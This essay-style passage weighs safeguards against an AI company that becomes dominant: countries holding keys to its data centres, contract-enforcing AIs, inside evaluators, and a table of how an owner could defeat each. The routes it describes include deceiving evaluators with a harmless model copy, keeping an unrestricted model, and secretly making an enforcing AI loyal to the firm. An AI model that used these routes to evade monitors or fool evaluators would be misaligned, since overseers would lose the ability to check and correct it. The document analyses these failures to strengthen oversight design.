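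Bostrom proposes that several countries each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular messages to the company's data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. He intends this to help foreign countries resist an American seizure of the company, but they could also use it against a company that broke its own agreements.

Suppose 15 countries hold keys and any 10 of them can stop the data centres. The centres then run only while at least six countries keep sending messages that allow it. Cutting the connection would not help the company, because the machines stop when the messages do. But the company would need only six friendly governments to stay in business, and it could pay them well. If any three countries could stop the centres, the company would need 13 friendly governments, which would be much harder to arrange. But three governments could then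 make demands of the company, and of everyone who depended on it, by threatening a shutdown. In either case, the company could escape control by building new data centres without the mechanism, if nobody stopped it in time.

### Agreements that machines enforce

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could let people make promises they cannot take back. Two countries with automated armies could restrict both armies so that neither would carry out an order to break a treaty, and each country could check the other's restrictions. The countries could instead rely on "treaty bots", a third party's AI systems that would enforce the treaty against either side.

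A firm and a state could try something similar with a Windfall Clause. Before the firm became dominant, they would give an independent AI control of the firm's bank accounts and have it follow only the contract. Once profits passed the threshold, the AI would pay the distributor, and neither the chief executive nor a government minister could stop it. This would address the commitment problem because the firm, while still weak, would give up its ability to refuse to pay.

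The AI would need to control something the firm couldn't do without. Bank accounts might not be enough, because a firm whose robots supplied one another would have little use for money. The firm might also be the only organization capable of building the AI, and could then secretly make it loyal to the firm. An AI that nobody could update would have to supervise a firm whose own systems kept improving, but if someone could update it, the firm would try to win that person over.

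MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such agreements could last even if both sides came to regret them. Suppose the contract required the AI to shut down the firm's data centres whenever a payment was late. If an earthquake delayed a payment by a day, hospitals would lose systems they depend on. The firm and the state would both want an exception, but they designed the AI to allow none. Other mistakes might take longer to notice. A fund required to spend its money on the priorities of 2030 could be doing very little good a century later.

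A firm could also use this technology to protect itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention irrevocable commitments to retaliate, even at the retaliator's own expense. A firm might bind its AI to destroy its data centres if the government tried to seize them. If the country depended on those data centres, the government might not dare to try. A founder could also keep a copy of a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replace the firm's AI workforce with new copies of it.

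An expiry date would limit the harm from a bad agreement, much as the East India Company's 20-year charters gave Parliament regular chances to change the terms. But a firm that expected to keep growing could wait for the agreement to expire and then bargain from a far stronger position.

### Evaluators inside the company

Any of these safeguards could fail without outsiders noticing. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Seventeen days later, both companies signed the White House Accord, which added a promise to use an outside auditor. These promises are too recent to show how a company would treat evaluators it no longer wanted.

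Bostrom describes an older version of the idea, in which the US government stations its own employees at defence contractors' sites to monitor production, quality and compliance with contracts. He suggests that the government could also place representatives inside an AGI company, because ordinary regulation may not keep up with the technology. Inspectors at a defence contractor have considerable leverage because they work for its main customer, whereas an independent evaluator invited by the company may have no power beyond the access the company allows.

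An evaluator with enough access could see things that outside tests would miss, such as engineers training a model without its usual refusals, or the company running its factories with a different model from the one that had passed its tests. She could advise the company to stop but not force it to, so her warning would matter only if it reached someone who could act in time, such as a regulator or the countries holding keys to the data centres.

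A determined owner could cancel an evaluator's pass, or let her stay and show her a harmless copy of the system. Cancelling the pass would alert officials, which would be valuable if the state could still respond. The harmless copy is more worrying because the evaluator might then honestly report that nothing was wrong. Evaluators are probably most useful before a firm becomes dominant, while officials can still act on their findings.

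### The day the firm wants to remove the safeguard

The table covers the case where a firm has become dominant, its owner decides to remove whatever still restricts him, and the courts can no longer stop him.

| Safeguard | What has to exist beforehand | How the owner could remove it | Would it still work that day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Reliable training, tests and a ban on unrestricted agents | Retrain it, use an unrestricted copy or change the law | Possibly, if he can't do it without the AI's help |
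| Switches on equipment | Switches that the firm can't bypass | Buy them, disable them or build new equipment | Yes, while replacement is slow |
| Shares with votes | Wide ownership of the votes as well as the profits | Ignore the vote | No, unless the firm's AI obeys the board |
| Keys to data centres | Locks in the hardware and independent countries holding keys | Win over enough countries or build elsewhere | Yes, while the firm needs those data centres |
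| AI that enforces a contract | An independent AI with control of something essential | Corrupt it early or outgrow it | Yes, if both attempts fail |
| Embedded evaluators | Full access and somebody able to act on a warning | Shut them out or deceive them | Only as a warning |

Voting shares and evaluators look weakest on this test, because the owner can defeat them by ignoring people. The other safeguards physically stop something he needs or withhold help. That gives outsiders some time, but a switch or key that can stop the owner's projects can just as easily stop a hospital's computers.

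The proposals would probably work better together. The biggest weakness of switches and keys is that the firm can build new equipment without them. If the law required them on all new equipment, law-following agents would refuse to design or build anything that lacked them, and the safeguards could grow with the firm. Evaluators could check that the agents had not changed. But all of this would depend on the law not changing and on nobody having kept an unrestricted model. A government-led project would need the same protections, and the officials in charge might be able to change the law more easily than a company could.
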